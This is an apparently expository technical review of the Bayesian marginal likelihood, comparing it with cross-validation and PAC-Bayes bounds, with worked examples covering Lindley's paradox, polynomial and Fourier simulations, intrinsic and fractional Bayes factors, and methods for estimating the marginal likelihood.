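Hu and Hodgkinson correctly write that any approximation of the negative log marginal likelihood "directly controls an upper bound" on the true loss, but a model with a smaller bound does not necessarily perform better.

The guarantee is for one random draw from the posterior, whereas Bayesian forecasters normally use the Bayesian model average. *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions* (2026) describes the problem as a logarithm in the "wrong" place, since the bound limits the average of the log-losses and the forecaster wants the log-loss of the average. Because the negative logarithm is convex, the model average's loss is never higher than the expected loss of a random draw. The bound therefore holds for the model average too, but it doesn't reflect the improvement from averaging. If the coin is fair,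 a random draw from the posterior after head, head, tail has an expected loss of 0.83 on the next toss, and the averaged forecast has 0.71.

For classifiers the gap can be very large. Germain and colleagues note that a majority vote can be perfect even when each random draw is barely better than guessing, because it only needs slightly more than half the draws to be right on every example. Lotfi and colleagues describe the same effect in neural networks, where spreading the posterior over several separate good solutions improves the averaged forecast a lot but hardly changes the bound, because the solutions are about equally good individually. In 2022, Morningstar and others proposed bounds that target the averaged forecast directly.

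A more serious difficulty is that the prior has to be fixed before seeing the data. Suppose the labels are coin tosses unrelated to the inputs, and an analyst has $2^{100}$ candidate rules, each of which assigns probability 0.9 to a randomly chosen label for each input. There is a 63% chance that at least one rule matches all 100 training labels. Such a rule has marginal likelihood $0.9^{100}$, and if the analyst applies the formula as though it had been the only candidate, the bound is 0.18. But the rule is right on only half of new inputs, so its average loss on them is 1.20.

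The guarantee still holds if the analyst corrects for the number of models compared. With $k$ candidates, replacing $\delta$ by $\delta/k$ makes all $k$ bounds hold together with probability $1-\delta$, which has the same effect as adding $\log k$ to the KL divergence. In the example, this raises the bound to 1.38, safely above the true value. The correction is small for an ordinary comparison. With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 observations, it adds only 0.0007 per observation.

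Gradient-based tuning of continuous hyperparameters searches infinitely many priors, so this correction gives no guarantee, and the tuned model can overfit, as happens with flexible Gaussian processes. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that the analyst then loses any guarantee. The analyst could recover one by rounding each hyperparameter to one of 1,000 preset values, which adds $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ to the correction per hyperparameter. The total is small for ten hyperparameters, but too large for a useful bound with 10,000 hyperparameters and 10,000 observations. Germain and colleagues instead put a prior on the hyperparameters and average over them. With $k$ candidates, the sum of all their marginal likelihoods then replaces the best one in the bound, still divided by $k$. The sum is never smaller than its largest term, so averaging gives a guarantee at least as good as selection does.

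A loose bound is not evidence of a bad model. Making the prior ten times wider on each of 1,000 well-determined parameters barely changes the forecasts, but with 10,000 observations it lowers the log marginal likelihood by about 0.23 per observation. In the two-label example, that would raise the bound from 0.33 to 0.79, which is too high to be useful.

According to Lotfi and colleagues, the tightest bounds for neural networks come from pruning them, storing their weights at low precision and confining the weights to a small subspace, all of which hurt performance on new data. Adding parameters usually improves performance but loosens the bounds. They also note that these bounds typically use a single Gaussian for $q$, with no attempt to match the Bayesian posterior, so the exact link to the marginal likelihood no longer holds.

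### Conditioning on part of the data

The prior has to be independent only of the data that enter the bound. The formula therefore also works for the conditional marginal likelihood of the data after the first $m-1$ observations. Lotfi and colleagues write this as

$$\mathbb E_{\text{posterior}}L\le a+\frac{b-a}{1-e^{a-b}}\Big[1-e^a\big(p(D_{\ge m}\mid D_{<m})\,\delta\big)^{1/(n-m+1)}\Big],$$

where the posterior on the left still uses all $n$ observations.

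Suppose that a vague prior gives the two-label classifier an average loss of 1.0 on its first 100 forecasts and 0.2 on the next 900. The full marginal likelihood gives a bound of 0.51, and conditioning on the first 100 observations lowers it to 0.34. Conditioning on too many observations loosens the bound, because the $\log(1/\delta)$ term is divided by the number of remaining points. With a single point left, as in leave-one-out, the bound is 2.46, above the largest loss the classifier can have.

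Lotfi and colleagues cite work by Dziugaite and others showing that data-dependent priors often give tighter bounds than even the best fixed prior, and take this as a further argument for the conditional marginal likelihood. The formula covers one split chosen in advance, so it does not directly apply to the cumulative cross-validation score, which averages over all splits. As before, the formula no longer holds if we tune continuous hyperparameters on the later observations.

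### Counting functions instead of weights

Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, apply the idea to neural networks that classify their training data perfectly. Their prior is over functions, that is, over the labels that a network with random weights would give to every input. Let $P(S)$ be the probability that such a network gets all $m$ training labels right. It is the marginal likelihood of a model that allows no errors. Their theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set and $1-\gamma$ over a draw from the posterior, the error rate $\varepsilon$ of that draw satisfies

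$$-\ln(1-\varepsilon)<\frac{\ln\frac1{P(S)}+\ln m+\ln\frac1\delta+\ln\frac1\gamma}{m-1}.$$

With 10,000 training images and $\delta = \gamma = 0.05$, the bound on the error is 9.7% if $\ln(1/P(S))$ is 1,000. If the random networks are no more likely to produce the right labels than any others, so that $P(S)=2^{-10{,}000}$, the bound is 50.1%, which is about the error rate of guessing. Unlike most PAC-Bayes bounds, this one limits the error of the individual draw, not just the average over draws.

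Working with functions matters because many weight settings compute the same function. Swapping two hidden neurons, for example, changes the weights but not the outputs. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove that the KL divergence between distributions over functions is never larger than between the corresponding distributions over weights. A Gaussian around one trained solution leaves out the equivalent solutions, so its divergence from the prior is much larger than necessary.

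They also use the chain rule to work out how tight the bound is. Each new point multiplies $P(S)$ by the probability that a posterior draw labels it correctly, so for small errors $\ln(1/P(S))$ is roughly the sum of the error rates at every earlier training size. If the error falls like $m^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the average error over the learning curve is $1/(1-\alpha)$ times the error at the end. For $\alpha=0.5$ the bound is about twice the true error, however large the training set (the constant is larger if errors vary a lot between test points). The marginal likelihood and leave-one-out differ in the same way, since the first depends on the area under a learning curve and the second on its endpoint.

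They ran more than 1,000 experiments on 19 architectures and five image data sets reduced to two classes. They trained every network to zero training error and compared the bound with the error on test images. When they corrupted a growing share of the labels, the bound rose with the error. With large enough training sets, the bound generally ranked the data sets correctly by difficulty. Its learning curves fell at rates close to the measured ones, and it tracked many of the differences between architectures. To get $P(S)$, they replaced each network by its infinitely wide limit, a Gaussian process, and then approximated that as well. They think the second approximation explains some of the mismatch in the rates. The computation grows with the cube of the training set size, which limits the method to about 100,000 images.

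### Bounds that ignore the training run

Most other measures of generalisation for neural networks use the trained weights. Zhang and Louis (2025) argue in *Position* that many of these are fragile, meaning that small changes to training that barely affect test error can change the measure drastically. One example is the path norm, which measures the size of the weights along all the routes through a network. For ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on pictures of clothing, the path norm started near $10^5$ with one common optimiser and near $10^{-1}$ with another at the same learning rate. Cutting the learning rate tenfold raised the second value to between $10^5$ and $10^6$. A well-regarded PAC-Bayes measure based on the weights was steadier, but gave nearly the same values for an easy data set of handwritten digits and a hard one of colour photographs.

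They then tested the function-space bound on handwritten digits with shuffled pixels. Shuffling every image the same way should not affect a fully connected network, whose architecture ignores which pixels are neighbours, but it should hurt a ResNet. Shuffling each image independently at random destroys the signal for both. The ranges in the table come from different optimisers and stopping rules.

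| Network | Pixels | Test error | Function-space bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Original | about 0.03 | 0.142 |
| Fully connected | One shared shuffle | about 0.03 | 0.142 |
| Fully connected | Independent shuffles | 0.49–0.50 | 0.532 |
| ResNet-50 | Original | 0.014–0.025 | 0.101 |
| ResNet-50 | One shared shuffle | 0.041–0.060 | 0.170 |
| ResNet-50 | Independent shuffles | 0.44–0.46 | 0.504 |

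The bound changed in the right direction every time. The ResNet's path norm ranged from 0.016 to 3,375 depending on the training choices.

A bound of 0.142 is weak, though, for an error of 0.03. A test set of 10,000 images would give a much tighter one, because the true error would then be at most 0.012 above the measured error with probability at least 95%. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) reports that PAC-Bayes bounds now give meaningful values for deep networks, including large language models. But *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be* (2026) finds the best of them significantly weaker than estimates from held-out data.

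The function-space bound is stable partly because it depends only on the architecture and the training data, so switching the optimiser, the batch size or the length of training cannot change it. Zhang and Louis concede that stability alone proves little, since a count of parameters is perfectly stable but a poor guide to generalisation. Because the calculation uses the infinite-width limit, it also misses the effect of a network's width, as well as feature learning, in which a finite-width network develops its own representation of the data. The theorem strictly applies only to draws from the Bayesian posterior. Its use for networks trained in the normal way rests on experiments by Mingard and others, in which ordinary training found functions with roughly the probabilities that the posterior gives them.

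Two networks that fit the same training set can also have very different test errors, even though the marginal likelihood is the same for both. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (Zhang, Reid and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of adding an "attack set" to the training data, which changes the test error but not the marginal likelihood of the original training set. The paper instead uses $P(f)$, the prior probability of the function that the trained network computes, rather than the total prior probability of all functions that fit. An older bound by McAllester limits the error of a function with no training mistakes to $(\ln\frac1{P(f)}+\ln\frac1\delta)/m$. In the paper's experiments on digits and photographs, $\log P(f)$ predicted test error more reliably than measures of how flat the loss is around the trained weights.

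## Simulated data: how the prior and the first few predictions decide the result

One of the terms in the log marginal likelihood uses no training data at all. It is the leave-$n$-out score,

$$S(n)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\int p(y_i\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta,$$

in which the model forecasts every point from the prior alone. Fong and Holmes describe this term as a score for how well the analyst specified the prior. A vague prior on a real-valued parameter can make it as negative as one likes. They add that a tenth of all the terms come from forecasts that use, on average, less than 5% of the data. With 100 points, those are the forecasts trained on zero to nine points. Simulations are a good way to see how much these early terms matter, because the experimenter knows which model generated the data.

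### Lindley's paradox

Suppose the data come from a Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown mean, and the prior on the mean is a Gaussian centred on 0 with standard deviation $\tau$. The forecast for observation $i$ has variance

$$\frac{1+i\tau^2}{1+(i-1)\tau^2}.$$

For the first observation this is $1+\tau^2$. Widening the prior from $\tau=1$ to $\tau=100$ raises it from 2 to 10,001, which lowers the log density at the centre of the forecast by $\tfrac12\log(10{,}001/2)\approx4.26$. For the second observation, the variance rises only from 1.5 to 2.0, at a cost of 0.14. The third costs 0.06, and the next 97 cost 0.14 between them. The total is 4.60, almost exactly $\log100$. (An observation away from 0 recovers a little of this under the wide prior, about 0.25 if it is one unit away.)

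Now compare this model with one that fixes the mean at exactly 0. In the product of the forecast variances, each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves $v=1+n\tau^2$. The Bayes factor in favour of a zero mean is then

$$\mathrm{BF}_{01}=\sqrt v\;e^{-(1-1/v)\,z^2/2},$$

where $z=\sqrt n\,\bar y$ is the sample mean in units of its standard error. The square root is the cost of a vague prior, and the exponential is the gain from fitting the mean. The exponential never drops below $e^{-z^2/2}$, while the square root has no upper limit. So whatever the data are, a wide enough prior makes the Bayes factor favour the zero mean.

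Jeffreys described the effect in 1939, and Dennis Lindley drew attention to its conflict with significance tests in 1957. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) credits Maurice Bartlett with a crucial correction to Lindley's paper, also in 1957. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (Robert, 2013) gives an example with $\tau=1$, $z=1.96$ and 16,818 observations. A standard test rejects a zero mean at the 5% level, while a Bayesian who began with even odds gives a zero mean a probability of 95%.

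Lindley's version lets $n$ grow while $z$ stays fixed. Robert does not find this troubling because real data don't behave that way. If the mean is 0, $z$ fluctuates around 0, and if it isn't, $z$ grows without limit and the Bayes factor correctly favors a nonzero mean. *Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors* (2017) similarly concludes that the conflict occurs with vanishing probability in large samples. But $n$ and $\tau^2$ enter the formula only as a product, so widening the prior has the same effect as adding data at fixed $z$, and an analyst can widen the prior at any sample size.

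Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, shows that for any $|z|>1$ the Bayes factor changes direction at a single positive value $k$ of $n\tau^2$, the solution of $(1+k)\log(1+k)=z^2k$. With 50 observations and $z=2$, the flip comes at $\tau=0.99$. A prior with $\tau=0.8$ gives a Bayes factor of 0.83, which favours a non-zero mean, and one with $\tau=1.5$ gives 1.47, which favours zero. Lovric regards a reversal of direction as worse than ordinary sensitivity to the prior. In this example, though, even prior odds would give a probability of 45% or 60% for the zero mean, which is weak evidence either way. With $z=3$ the flip comes at $\tau=12.7$, so two analysts with sensible priors would agree on the direction.

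In the large-sample example, with 5,000 observations and $z=1.96$, widening the prior from $\tau=0.05$ to $\tau=2$ raises the Bayes factor from 0.62 to 20.7. Leave-one-out cross-validation gives nearly the same result for both priors. By the large-sample rule, it keeps the extra parameter whenever $z^2$ exceeds 2, however wide the prior.

### Similar forecasts with different scores

Lotfi and colleagues simulated this Gaussian model. Once the prior variance exceeded 10, increasing it further barely changed the forecast for new data, but the marginal likelihood kept falling sharply. They also plotted learning curves for three priors of different widths. After five observations the three forecasts were almost indistinguishable, but the marginal likelihood strongly favoured the prior that best predicted the first observation.

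They then built a model to show that the ranking can be wrong as well as arbitrary. Its prior has a mean of 2 and a variance of only 0.07. The model fits the data poorly, yet it has a higher marginal likelihood than a vague model that fits them well.

For example, suppose 20 observations average exactly 1. Under the misplaced prior, the next forecast is centred on 1.42, because the narrow prior pulls the estimate toward its own centre. Under a vague prior, centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 100, the forecast is centred on 1.00. If the true mean is 1, the vague model's log score is better by about 0.08 per new observation. But the marginal likelihood still favours the misplaced prior by about 4.5 to 1. If the average stayed at 1, it would start to favour the vague model after about 64 observations in total.

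In the conference poster *Bayesian Model Selection*, Kirsch (2023) separates two reasons for a bad score. One is misspecification, which worsens every forecast, however much data arrive. The other is prior-data conflict, where a suitable parameter value exists but the prior made it unlikely. This effect fades as the data outweigh the prior. The marginal likelihood adds the two effects together. In the last example, the misplaced prior and the vague prior both suffer only from conflict, so the comparison depends on which conflict has lowered the score more so far.

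### Polynomial regression with a known answer

The learning curves described earlier come from 100 points that Fong and Holmes simulated from a straight line with intercept 1, slope 0.5 and noise variance 1. They compared polynomial models of degree 0, 1 and 2. All three models had the same vague prior on the intercept, so that prior does not affect the comparison. The other coefficients had Gaussian priors centred on 0, with a variance of 0.1, 1 or 10,000. The cumulative cross-validation score leaves out up to $P$ points, and they multiplied it by $100/P$ to put it on the scale of the whole data set.

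| Degree | Prior variance | Log marginal likelihood | Cumulative, $P=90$ | Cumulative, $P=50$ | Cumulative, $P=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | −158.82 | −153.80 | −153.21 | −153.06 |
| 1 | 0.1 | −155.57 | −150.39 | −149.55 | −149.27 |
| 1 | 1 | −156.26 | −150.77 | −149.66 | −149.34 |
| 1 | 10,000 | −160.81 | −150.91 | −149.68 | −149.35 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −156.12 | −150.94 | −149.81 | −149.38 |
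| 2 | 1 | −157.80 | −151.90 | −150.04 | −149.50 |
| 2 | 10,000 | −166.93 | −152.30 | −150.08 | −149.53 |

With a prior variance of 1, the straight line has the highest marginal likelihood, about 13 times that of the constant. With a variance of 10,000, the marginal likelihood favours the constant by about 7 to 1, although the data are the same and contain a clear slope.

Widening the prior on a coefficient lowers the log marginal likelihood by about the log of the widening factor. Raising the variance from 1 to 10,000 makes the prior 100 times wider, and $\log100\approx4.61$. The straight line has one coefficient with this prior, and its log marginal likelihood falls by 4.55. The quadratic has two, and its log marginal likelihood falls by 9.13, compared with $2\log100\approx9.21$. The falls are slightly smaller than the rule predicts, partly because the narrower prior also slightly lowers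 the marginal likelihood when coefficients are away from 0. By the same rule, the constant overtakes the straight line at a prior standard deviation of about 14, and each further tenfold widening multiplies the Bayes factor in its favour by ten.

The cumulative score is highest for the straight line (degree 1) in every column and under every prior. At $P=90$, raising the prior variance from 1 to 10,000 changes the straight line's score by only 0.14 and the quadratic's by 0.40. But the straight line's margin over the quadratic shrinks as $P$ falls. Under the widest prior it is 1.39 at $P=90$, 0.40 at $P=50$ and 0.18 at $P=10$, which is a difference of only 0.018 before rescaling. As with leave-one-out, when $P$ is small the prior has almost no effect on the score, but a useless coefficient barely lowers it either.

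This is one simulated data set, and few analysts would defend a prior standard deviation of 100 for a slope of 0.5. Such vague priors are common, however, because analysts pick them to keep the prior from influencing the estimates.

### Does family history predict diabetes?

Their second example uses real data on 332 Pima Indian women to test whether a measure of family history, the diabetes pedigree function, helps to predict diabetes once glucose concentration and blood pressure are in the model. The model is a probit regression, which passes a weighted sum of the inputs through the Gaussian cumulative distribution to get a probability. A scale $g$ multiplies the prior variance of the weights.

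| Scale of the prior | Pedigree included? | Log marginal likelihood | Cumulative score, $P=0.9n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g=n$ | Yes | −168.93 | −165.87 |
| $g=n$ | No | −170.00 | −167.37 |
| $g=10n$ | Yes | −173.10 | −166.28 |
| $g=10n$ | No | −173.05 | −167.64 |

At $g=n$ the Bayes factor favours including the pedigree function by 2.9 to 1. Multiplying the prior variance by ten should reduce the log Bayes factor by about $\tfrac12\log10\approx1.15$, because the larger model has one extra weight. It falls by 1.12, which leaves the two models level. The cumulative score favours including the pedigree function at both scales, by 1.50 and 1.36. Fong and Holmes also sampled the weight's posterior under both priors and found the two posteriors indistinguishable and clearly away from 0.

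They call the result at $g=n$ strong evidence, which overstates a Bayes factor of 2.9. The wider prior produces only a tie here, not a confident wrong answer. The example is still useful because a much milder change of prior than in the polynomial example is enough to remove the support for a variable whose estimated effect has not changed.

### The Fourier simulation

In both of those examples the prior was vague on purpose. Lotfi and colleagues looked at a prior that seems reasonable. They generated data from a sum of waves,

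$$f(x)=\sum_{d=1}^{9}\big(a_d\sin(dx)+b_d\cos(dx)\big),$$

where each coefficient came from a Gaussian with standard deviation $1/d^2$, so that the faster waves were much smaller. They drew 100 inputs between 0 and 1 and added noise with standard deviation 0.1. One model had all nine orders and therefore contained the truth. Its rival stopped at order 3. Both gave every coefficient a standard Gaussian prior, with standard deviation 1.

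The order-9 model fitted the true curve much better, and after about 50 observations it also predicted the next observation better. Yet at $n=100$ the log marginal likelihood was 53.8 for order 3 and 28.9 for order 9, a Bayes factor of more than $10^{10}$ in favor of the worse model. Averaged over 200 orderings of the data, the log marginal likelihood of order 9 did not catch up until $n=297$. This is the catch-up phenomenon again, with the early losses caused by a prior that gives the fast waves the same expected size as the slow ones.

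They also compared the log conditional marginal likelihood of the last 15 points given the first 85, and print 11.45 for order 3 and 28.9 for order 9. The 28.9 can't be right. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, no forecast density can be above 3.99, whose logarithm is 1.38, so 15 points can score at most 20.8. The 28.9 looks like a repeat of the order-9 marginal likelihood. Their learning curves suggest a value near 13.3 instead. Order 9 makes up a deficit of 24.9 on order 3 between $n=100$ and $n=297$, or about 0.13 per point, which would put it about 1.9 ahead over 15 points. A forecaster who knew the true curve would also expect to score about 13.3. The conditional marginal likelihood therefore probably favours the better model, but by around 2 log units instead of the 17 that the printed numbers imply.

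The conflict disappears with a better prior. Lotfi and colleagues refitted the order-9 model with the prior standard deviation of each coefficient set to $1/d^2$, as in the process that generated the data. At $n=100$, its forecasts were nearly identical to those of the original order-9 model, and its conditional marginal likelihood was comparable. Its marginal likelihood was comparable to that of order 3. It also predicted well at small sample sizes, where order 3 had been ahead. They take this as evidence against the rule that small data sets need small models. In practice nobody knows the generating distribution, but the weaker assumption that higher-frequency waves have smaller amplitudes is often reasonable, and it would remove much of the penalty.

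### Dropping the early predictions

Fong and Holmes propose the cumulative score as a remedy. They suggest scoring a fixed 90% or 50% of the points, or setting $P$ to the larger of $0.9n$ and $n-10d$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. Under the second rule, the model trains on ten points per parameter or a tenth of the data, whichever is smaller. With 10,000 observations and three parameters, it trains on 30 points. They also suggest reporting the discarded part of the sum separately to assess the prior, but using only the retained part to evaluate the models.

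This requires refitting the model for many splits, and the result depends on the choice of $P$, for which there is no firm rule. In the Fourier example the learning curves cross at about 50 points. With $n=100$ and $P=0.9n$, the score would still include about 40 training sizes at which order 3 is ahead, so it might still favour order 3. Starting at 50 points would avoid this, but an analyst would only know that after plotting the curves.

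Kirsch makes the same objection in general terms. When data are scarce and the model with the better prior is also more misspecified, any average over part of the learning curve can favour the model that generalises worse. This applies to the cumulative score, the conditional marginal likelihood and methods based on training speed.

Fong and Holmes also warn that averaging over splits can be unstable. If half of the observations are 0 and half are 1, some split will put nearly all the zeros in the training set, and a model that then assigns nearly all its probability to 0 will score very badly on the rest. They suggest the median or a trimmed mean over splits as a more stable summary. The danger is small for the coin with unknown bias. With 100 tosses and 50 heads, the worst split into halves scores −67.5, against about −35 for a typical one, but it is only one of about $10^{29}$ splits.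 The danger is greater for models whose predictions quickly become nearly certain.

### Intrinsic and fractional Bayes factors

Statisticians met this problem earlier in its extreme form, the improper prior. *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* (2020) explains that the arbitrary constant in an improper prior cancels in the posterior but not in the Bayes factor.

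Berger and Pericchi's intrinsic Bayes factor uses a minimal training sample to remove such constants. *Training samples in objective Bayesian model selection* defines this as a subset of the data that makes the posterior proper and contains no smaller subset that does. It usually has as many points as the model has parameters, according to *Bayesian model selection* (2021), an application to the fundamental physical constants. Data used for training can't help compare the models, so a minimal sample leaves the most data for the comparison. The Bayes factor for the remaining data is the Bayes factor for all the data divided by the one for the training sample, and the arbitrary constants cancel.

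For the Gaussian mean with a flat prior, one point $y_\ell$ is enough, and the result is

$$\mathrm{BF}_{01}=\sqrt n\;e^{-z^2/2}\;e^{\,y_\ell^2/2}.$$

The constant is gone, but the answer depends on which point the analyst trains on, a problem that *A universal robust bound for the intrinsic Bayes factor* (2024) also notes. With 50 observations and $z=2$, training on a point at 0 gives 0.96, and training on a point at 2 gives 7.1. The usual solution is to average over all minimal training samples. *Bounds on Intrinsic Bayes Factors and Least Favorable Intrinsic Priors* (2026) lists arithmetic, geometric, harmonic, expected and median versions, and singles out the arithmetic version because in large samples it matches an ordinary Bayes factor with a particular proper prior.

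Anthony O'Hagan's fractional Bayes factor (1995) avoids choosing a training sample. *On the safe use of prior densities for Bayesian model selection* (2022) describes how the method raises the likelihood of the whole data set to a small power $b$ to turn the improper prior into a proper one, then compares the models with the remaining power, $1-b$. A standard choice, which *Generalization of Jeffreys' divergence based priors for Bayesian hypothesis testing* (2008) follows, is $b=m/n$, where $m$ is the size of the minimal training sample. For the Gaussian mean, the fractional Bayes factor is $b^{-1/2}\exp\{-(1-b)z^2/2\}$. The method doesn't require averaging over training samples, but it is no longer a score for successive forecasts because no actual part of the data serves as the training set.

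The table shows all of these for the example with 50 observations and $z=2$. Values above 1 favour a zero mean. The intrinsic and cumulative figures are calculated assuming that the observations have a sample variance of 1 and, for the median and arithmetic versions, a Gaussian shape.

| Method | Bayes factor for a zero mean |
|---|---|
| Prior standard deviation 0.8 | 0.83 |
| Prior standard deviation 1.5 | 1.47 |
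| Prior standard deviation 100 | 96 |
| Intrinsic, median | 1.2 |
| Intrinsic, arithmetic | 1.4 |
| Intrinsic, geometric | 1.6 |
| Fractional, $b=1/50$ | 1.0 |
| Fractional, $b=1/10$ | 0.52 |
| Cumulative score, 5 training points | 0.82 |
| Cumulative score, 25 training points | 0.67 |

The remedies all avoid the absurd 96 to 1, but their answers range from about 0.5 to 1.6. They replace the choice of prior width with a choice of average, $b$ or $P$, and for data this ambiguous, that choice still determines whether the answer is above or below 1. Fong and Holmes point out that the original intrinsic method also fails when a model has many more parameters than there are observations, because no subset of the data is large enough to train on.

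### Better priors, and the case for sensitivity

The other option is to keep the marginal likelihood and choose the prior more carefully. *The prior can generally only be understood* (2017) warns that to use marginal likelihoods you must be willing to "defend every detail of your prior", including details that don't visibly affect the posterior. *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* mentions replacing a point hypothesis, such as a mean of exactly 0, with a small interval, so that one prior covers both hypotheses and any constant in it cancels.

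An analyst who can't settle on one prior can report the Bayes factor for a range of them. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) describes this practice, which is nearly instantaneous for simple nested hypotheses, where an estimate and its standard error are enough, but can require a prohibitive amount of computation for complex models. In the polynomial example, the analysis would show that the Bayes factor favors the straight line for every prior standard deviation from about 0.3 to 14, which is more informative than either single answer.

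Some statisticians do not think this sensitivity to the prior needs a remedy. *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* (2021) explains that Bayes factors compare the predictions models make before they are fitted to the data, so they can depend strongly on the prior even when the posterior does not. For the same reason, Lotfi and colleagues do not count the sensitivity as a defect. Robert similarly argues that as the prior widens without limit, the probability it gives to any region compatible with the data shrinks to zero, so someone completely undecided about the alternative has no grounds for choosing it.

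The polynomial example supports this view if we take the prior literally. A Gaussian with standard deviation 100 gives a slope between −1 and 1 a probability of only 0.8%, so under this prior the slope is probably in the tens or hundreds. That hypothesis predicted the data worse than a slope of exactly zero did, so a Bayes factor of 7 against it is reasonable.

The result is misleading only if the analyst did not intend the prior as a hypothesis and wanted to know whether to include a slope in the forecasts. According to Lotfi and colleagues, this is the usual situation in model selection, where people compare models because they are unsure which prior is reasonable.

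## How accurately the two quantities can be computed

The identity between the marginal likelihood and cross-validation holds for exact values, which are available only for a few simple models. For other models, analysts estimate the two quantities by different methods, which have different errors. When the two criteria rank models differently, the cause may be estimation error alone.

These errors can be large. Vehtari and Bockting (2026), in *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, computed the leave-one-out score of a Poisson model for cockroach counts in two standard ways. One result was about 17 nats too low and the other about 21 too high (a nat is one unit of log score with natural logarithms). The two results for this one model therefore differ by about 38 nats, a gap that would normally settle a comparison between two different models.

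### Sampling estimates of the marginal likelihood

The marginal likelihood is the average of the likelihood over the prior, so it can be estimated by drawing parameter values from the prior and averaging their likelihoods. This method is unbiased, but nearly all the draws land where the likelihood is negligible, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the few that land where the posterior is concentrated.

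Importance sampling draws from a proposal distribution $q$ instead and corrects for the difference:

$$p(D)\approx\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{p(D\mid\theta_s)\,p(\theta_s)}{q(\theta_s)},\qquad \theta_s\sim q .$$

If $q$ were the exact posterior, every term would equal $p(D)$ and one draw would be enough. But computing the posterior density requires the unknown $p(D)$, so analysts use an approximation such as a fitted Gaussian. An approximation that is too wide is safer than one that is too narrow. If the posterior and $q$ are both Gaussian, the estimate has infinite variance when the variance of $q$ is less than half the posterior's.

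Annealed importance sampling, which Radford Neal introduced in 2001, moves from the prior to the posterior through intermediate distributions proportional to $p(D\mid\theta)^\beta p(\theta)$, with $\beta$ rising from 0 to 1 in small steps. It multiplies the importance weights between neighbouring distributions. Lotfi and colleagues cite Grosse and others (2015), who use this method to get both a lower and an upper bound on the marginal likelihood, which limits the error.

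The table shows roughly how many draws each approach needs for a standard error of 10%. The data are 50 observations with variance 1, and each parameter is an unknown mean with a prior standard deviation of 100. The middle row assumes ten steps, with fresh draws from each intermediate distribution.

| Draws from | One parameter | Ten parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The prior | 50,000 | $10^{29}$ |
| Ten intermediate distributions | 4,700 | 450,000 |
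| A Gaussian 20% wider than the posterior | 5 | 63 |

With 1,000 parameters, even the 20% mismatch in the last row requires about $10^{23}$ draws. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet successfully used sampling to estimate and optimise the marginal likelihood of models with millions of parameters. Annealing typically needs gradients over the full data set, and most sampling methods give no gradient for tuning the prior.

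The harmonic mean estimator reuses posterior draws, which most analysts already have, through the identity $1/p(D)=\mathbb E_{\text{posterior}}[1/p(D\mid\theta)]$, but it is notoriously inaccurate. If the prior standard deviation in the example rises from 10 to 100, the marginal likelihood falls by a factor of ten, but the posterior draws hardly change, and neither does the estimate. The missing factor comes from rare draws far out in the tail, which a sampler will almost never produce.

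Two recent papers modify the method to keep its variance finite. *Learned harmonic mean estimation of the marginal likelihood for multimodal posteriors* (2026) does this with a learned density that must lie inside the posterior. In *Simulation-consistent Estimation of the Marginal Likelihood for Block Models*, Metodiev, Perrot-Dockès and colleagues (2026) give an estimator for models that sort the members of a network into groups. Renumbering the groups does not change such a model, and their estimate does not depend on which numbering the sampler is using.

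Bridge sampling uses draws from both the posterior and a proposal $g$, usually a Gaussian fitted to a separate part of the posterior draws. For almost any function $h$,

$$p(D)=\frac{\mathbb E_g\big[p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,h(\theta)\big]}{\mathbb E_{\text{posterior}}\big[g(\theta)\,h(\theta)\big]} .$$

The best $h$ depends on $p(D)$ itself, so the software starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the answer settles. With that choice, no single term can become arbitrarily large. The two distributions still have to overlap, and when they don't, the usual error estimate is misleading. Micaletto and Vehtari (2025), in *Bridge Sampling Diagnostics*, show that the reported standard error of the log marginal likelihood cannot exceed about $\sqrt{\log 3}\approx1.05$, because each of the two averages contributes a relative variance of at most 1, which it reaches when a single draw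 carries all the weight. In one hierarchical model of state votes, the reported error was about 1.0 while repeated runs varied by 4.8, a factor of about 120 in the marginal likelihood. They advise trusting the reported error only below 0.3. *Overlap, Not Moments* (2026) proposes another diagnostic that recomputes the estimate with blocks of draws left out.

More data can make an estimate less accurate. *Bayesian Model Comparison for Nonlinear State Space Models without Posterior Sampling* (2026) compares four estimators on simulated series with a computing budget of one minute. Two of them reweight posterior draws to match the exact model. The effective sample size of the reweighted draws is only 0.1% to 3% of their number at 4,000 time points, and less than 0.5% at 8,000. The paper's own method, which needs no posterior draws, becomes more accurate as the series gets longer.

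### The variational bound and the Laplace approximation

Large models usually call for something cheaper than sampling. Variational inference picks the best $q$ from a convenient family, often Gaussians, and reports the evidence lower bound:

$$\log p(D)\ge\mathbb E_q\big[\log p(D\mid\theta)\big]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

The variational bound is lower than the log marginal likelihood by the KL divergence from $q$ to the true posterior, as in the comparison with the PAC-Bayes bounds. This gap differs between models, so the model with the higher bound may not have the higher marginal likelihood. If a posterior has 20 equal, well-separated peaks and $q$ covers one of them, the bound is too low by $\log 20\approx3.0$.

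The Laplace approximation is cheaper still, because it needs only a trained model. It replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on one optimum $\hat\theta$:

$$\log p(D)\approx\log p(D\mid\hat\theta)+\log p(\hat\theta)+\frac d2\log 2\pi+\frac12\log\det\Sigma ,$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $\Sigma^{-1}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $-\log\{p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\}$ at $\hat\theta$. The formula is exact if the posterior is Gaussian.

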